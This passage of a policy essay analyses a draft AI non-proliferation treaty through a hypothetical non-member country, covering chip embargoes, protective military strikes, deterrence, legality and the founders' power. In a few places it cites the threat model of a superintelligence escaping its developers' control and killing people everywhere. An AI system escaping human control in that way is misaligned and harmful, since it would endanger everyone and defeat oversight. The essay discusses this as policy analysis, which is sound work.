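Suppose Alder rents its 1,000 chips from a data centre in Westmark, an invented country that has not signed the treaty. Its training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations is three times the treaty's limit, and it uses more than sixty times as many chips as may be kept together without monitoring. But the treaty does not bind Westmark, so Alder has broken no law that applies to it.

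Members would nevertheless refuse to sell Westmark AI chips or the machines that make them. Other advanced chips, including those in ordinary phones and laptops, could go there only with the coalition's permission. Westmark would have trouble replacing its existing chips as they wore out. Alder could still rent monitored chips in a member country for permitted work, although members could end that too.

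In an essay about countries that stay outside the coalition, MIRI proposes further pressure, such as a ban on importing AI services developed there. MIRI concedes that some of these countries "ultimately pose no direct threat" to the coalition's aims, but argues that they still burden it. Members must pay to monitor them. A member might secretly move forbidden research there, and researchers who want to continue banned work might emigrate. Companies there could also undercut companies that bear the cost of the rules, and those companies might then press their own governments not to join.

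These are the passive risks from the start of this report, with countries in place of companies, and they don't all need the same response. Westmark could spare members most of the monitoring cost by admitting inspectors, and it could refuse to host research that members have banned. The complaint about cheaper competitors is weaker, because if Alder stayed within the limits, banning its services would protect members' companies without making anyone safer.

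The draft has no general exemption for a country that stays outside but meets the limits. The closest thing is a comment on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but whose statehood is disputed. Taiwan does not belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, yet it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities. The comment suggests a similar arrangement for AI. Westmark could reasonably ask why only Taiwan should have that option.

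Access to chips is meant to encourage countries to join, and the authors could rightly answer that an exemption would weaken that incentive. But the ozone treaty had one and still reached universal membership. If Westmark admits inspectors, stays within the limits and refuses to pass chips on to other outsiders, the coalition gets nearly all the safety it would get from Westmark's signature. It would lose only Westmark's acceptance of future amendments, which Westmark has good reasons to withhold.

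Beyond trade, the draft allows what it calls protective actions. A member may take them when it has credible evidence that anyone, inside the treaty or outside, is working towards superintelligence or is about to. They can go as far as seizing chips or destroying them by military force. Except in an emergency, a member must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Force must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, and must stop once the danger has ended. The member must publicly explain its actions and the conditions for ending them, and it may not annex territory or try to change the target country's government.

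### When an outsider's risk stops being passive

The case for force rests on the claim that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who presented a shorter version of the draft at a conference in 2026, argue that nobody yet knows how to make such a system act as its builders intend. If they are right, Westmark's good intentions don't reduce the danger. A system that escaped its developers' control could kill people in every country even if no thief, customer or rival did anything wrong. That risk is direct by the definition used here, and it resembles the risk from the untried device in Nozick's discussion of pre-emptive attack.

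Merely staying outside the treaty is very different, because Westmark would still have to make a further decision before anyone was in danger, even if it owned chips and hoped to build superintelligence one day. Under Nozick's rule, others would have to wait for that decision.

The paper rejects waiting because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A company might build a superintelligence without meaning to, so there may be no later decision to build one that others could wait for. This is a strong argument, and it puts a large enough training run in the same class as the epileptic's drive to work. The risk becomes direct when somebody starts a run that might produce a system nobody could control.

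The argument does not show that a training run of 10²⁴ operations is large enough to end the world. According to the paper, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that size by mid-2025, and none of them did so. The proposed limit is deliberately low, to leave a margin for better methods. That margin is a good reason to inspect Alder's data centre but a poor one to bomb it.

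The draft blurs this difference. It provides that unauthorised AI development above its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", and evidence of that aim permits force. Alder trains a model that is modest by current standards, and the treaty's definitions count this as an attempt to build something that could kill everyone. Members are presumably meant to use judgment, and the requirement of proportionality ought to restrain them. But before using force against a country that never accepted the definition, members should have evidence about the particular project, such as what its developers were trying to build and how close they were.

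In *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI compares the treaty's members to countries that set aside their quarrels to fight a common enemy, as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union did against Hitler. The comparison helps explain why the United States and China might cooperate. It fits Westmark less well, because Westmark is closer to a neutral country than to an enemy. The Allies had good reasons to stop neutral countries from supplying Germany, but staying out of the alliance did not make a country an aggressor.

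### Deterrence and lawful force

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a different arrangement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think the major powers may soon deter one another from destabilising AI projects because each could disable the others'. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which fear of retaliation kept both sides from using nuclear weapons. They say they are analysing a situation that may arise and are not calling for attacks.

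Deterrence requires no treaty, so the question of consent hardly comes up. No country joins or has a right to stay out. Each power decides for itself which projects are dangerous enough to stop. A country as weak as Westmark could be a target but could not deter anybody else, and without an agreed limit it could not know when it was safe.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) allows that deterrence would prevent a race, because a power that slows its rivals must expect them to slow it in return. But the paper finds it implausible that deterrence would halt progress permanently, and warns of military escalation. If AI projects became hard to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would make the balance dangerously unstable. MIRI also doubts deterrence, because it works on governments that expect to lose by going ahead, and some may instead believe that superintelligence would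 bring them unlimited wealth and power.

The most explicit defence of using law instead comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and expects superintelligence built by present methods to kill everyone. He published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The paper argues that the problem needs "force that has the shape of law", meaning state-backed force that applies to everyone on the same conditions and that people can predict and therefore avoid. Private violence lacks these features, and he thinks it would also fail in practice, because the companies would carry on without Altman and the public would turn against the cause. He wants Altman to fear only the law, and to be able to avoid its force by not building superintelligence.

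One reader replied that lawful force and state force are different. The reader argued that Parliament used force legitimately against Charles I in the English Civil War because it was defending rules the king had broken, and that some states use violence as capriciously as any mob. The objection doesn't justify vigilantes, who offer no rules, but it matters for treaties. If the United States bombed a data centre in Westmark because the president disliked Westmark's government, a state's order would not make the force lawful in Yudkowsky's sense.

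The MIRI draft meets his test better than deterrence does. Its training limits apply to the United States and China as well as to Westmark, and they are numbers an engineer can check in advance. It is less predictable than it could be, because the head of its technical body can change the limits immediately for thirty days, and members may skip the gentler steps in an emergency. By Kant's standard, it is also not law for Westmark, because Westmark could not bind the coalition's founders in return.

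The Security Council could supply some of what is missing by ordering all states to keep within a limit on AI training, as it has already ordered them to act against the spread of weapons to terrorists. Westmark would then have a duty that it had accepted in advance by joining the UN. The United States and China both have vetoes, so they would need to agree, as the draft already requires. They would also need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Needing this wider support would make it harder for the two governments to act, but also harder for them to present their own interests as the world's.

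### How large the danger is, and who may judge it

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and argue that no government would accept such a risk in any other field. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares that the draft draws on, calls the book's central thesis unproven. Even if the 10 per cent figure is right, it covers all future AI development, not any one project.

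Whether attacking Westmark's data centre would save more lives than it took depends on how likely the project there is to kill everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attack would kill 20 people and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war that kills a million. It would then kill 1,020 people on average. Stopping the project would save eight million lives on average if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, but only 80 if the chance were 1 in 100 million. The attack would kill as many people as it saved, on average, if the chance were about 1 in 8 million.

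Nobody can tell a risk of 1 in a million from one of 1 in 100 million for an unprecedented project. With stakes this high, almost any suspicion would seem to justify an attack, so Rothbard's objection that Nozick's argument about risk has no upper limit applies fully here. A rule that permitted force only against a project on a demonstrated path to superintelligence would miss some dangers, but it would also prevent governments from justifying any attack they liked by multiplying a tiny probability by eight billion lives.

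Intelligence agencies can also get the facts wrong. Suppose they watch 1,000 data centres outside the coalition, two of which hide a forbidden project, and they detect 95 per cent of such projects but wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent sites. On average they would raise about ten false alarms and two true ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because of weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. An alarm is therefore a good reason to ask for an inspection and to stop selling chips, since members can undo those measures if the alarm was false.

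A country that refuses every inspection is harder to clear of suspicion, and it can't complain much if that suspicion grows. But the draft requires only members to admit inspectors on request. It should at least require that an outsider be clearly offered an inspection before anyone uses force, unless the danger leaves no time for that.

The authors take escalation more seriously than any other objection. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that members should say beforehand that they would use force, so that nobody miscalculates. It accepts that war might result. The draft also forbids members to retaliate against one another for a justified protective action. Westmark and its allies have made no such promise, and a country with nuclear weapons might treat an attack on its data centres as an attack on the country.

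The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may act shortly before an attack arrives, but a training run is not an attack in the ordinary sense. The draft lists the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 among its precedents. It does not mention Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which the Security Council unanimously condemned. Precedents show that states do such things, but they do not prove that a measure is lawful or, as the draft itself says, effective.

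Threats can also invalidate the consent that the treaty needs. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. If Westmark signed only because the coalition had threatened to destroy its data centre for staying outside, the treaty might not bind it. Economic pressure does not legally void a treaty, which gives the coalition another reason to rely on pressure through chips and trade for as long as it can.

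### The power of the founders

Under the draft, an Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The two could amend the treaty by agreement between themselves. Other parties to the treaty could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council would not have to adopt their proposals. Even a country that signed would therefore accept duties that the United States and China could later change without its vote.

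The Council decides by consensus, so each founder could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. It reviews protective actions only after they have happened, and a finding against an action the United States had ordered would seem to need the American vote. Each founder would still watch the other with its own intelligence services, which gives China some protection. Westmark has no comparable service and would depend on the good faith of the United States and China, the two powers it had most reason to fear.

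A halt would also preserve the current distribution of AI capability. Companies could keep running the models they had already trained, and most of the best ones belong to American and Chinese companies. The halt would forbid countries that had trained none from catching up. India has long objected on the same grounds to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and requires all other members to go without them.

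MIRI's replies have some force. The founders would give up the most, since they are closest to building superintelligence, and MIRI acknowledges the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback. Council members would pay the treaty's regular budget. Poorer countries could receive technical help and use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial work. MIRI wants to keep membership open to all, and the Council could also add members. MIRI admits that authoritarian abuse is possible, but argues that without a treaty, a company that built a controllable superintelligence would leave power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people.

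Open membership answers the charge that the founders are shutting other countries out, but a country that joined would get chips and still have no vote on the decisions that bind it. The ozone fund's committee has equal numbers of richer and poorer countries, which shows that a treaty can share power and still work. A similar committee could decide how to share the coalition's computing clusters and hear complaints from outsiders who had lost access to chips. The founders could keep their veto over the training limits, because a bad vote on those might be fatal.

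Westmark's people would also benefit if the treaty prevented a catastrophe. Under Klosko's version of the fairness principle, Westmark might then be obliged to bear a fair share of the burden, but not to hand its chips to a council on which it has no seat.

### Why success with ozone may not carry over

Cutting CFCs benefited a country even if it acted alone. Barrett's 1999 essay *Montreal versus Kyoto* cites American government estimates that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion from its own cuts, mainly through fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. The treaty therefore had to persuade countries to cut only a little more than was already in their interest. A country that stops AI development alone gains much less. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might provide around six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the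 two countries would provide perhaps a couple of years, or longer if they could also restrain everyone else.

An outsider also had little to gain from CFCs except cheap refrigerators, and other chemicals soon worked nearly as well. A government that believes it can control a superintelligence sees a chance of military and economic dominance that nothing else could provide. The book's website argues that no leader who understood the danger would want to try, because the result would be death. That is persuasive if the danger is as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares think. But a leader who puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent might go ahead, and the trade ban would have to outweigh a much greater temptation than CFCs offered in 1987.

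The ozone treaty could also survive cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. By 2019 emissions had fallen again, and the worst result was a small delay in the ozone layer's recovery. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent something that must not happen even once, so its members would need to discover violations much sooner than six years after they began. This helps explain why its measures are harsher than the ozone treaty's, but it doesn't make them fair to a country that isn't cheating.

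The AI coalition would start from a stronger position in one respect. One Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company makes most of those chips, and three companies dominate the market for the memory they need. A country cut off from all of these would find it far harder to build its own supply than to build a CFC factory. But according to the draft, the computing power needed for a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. If research outside the coalition kept up that pace, then in a little over four years a run at the draft's lower threshold, which sixteen chips could finish in a week, could produce what now takes a run at the upper threshold.
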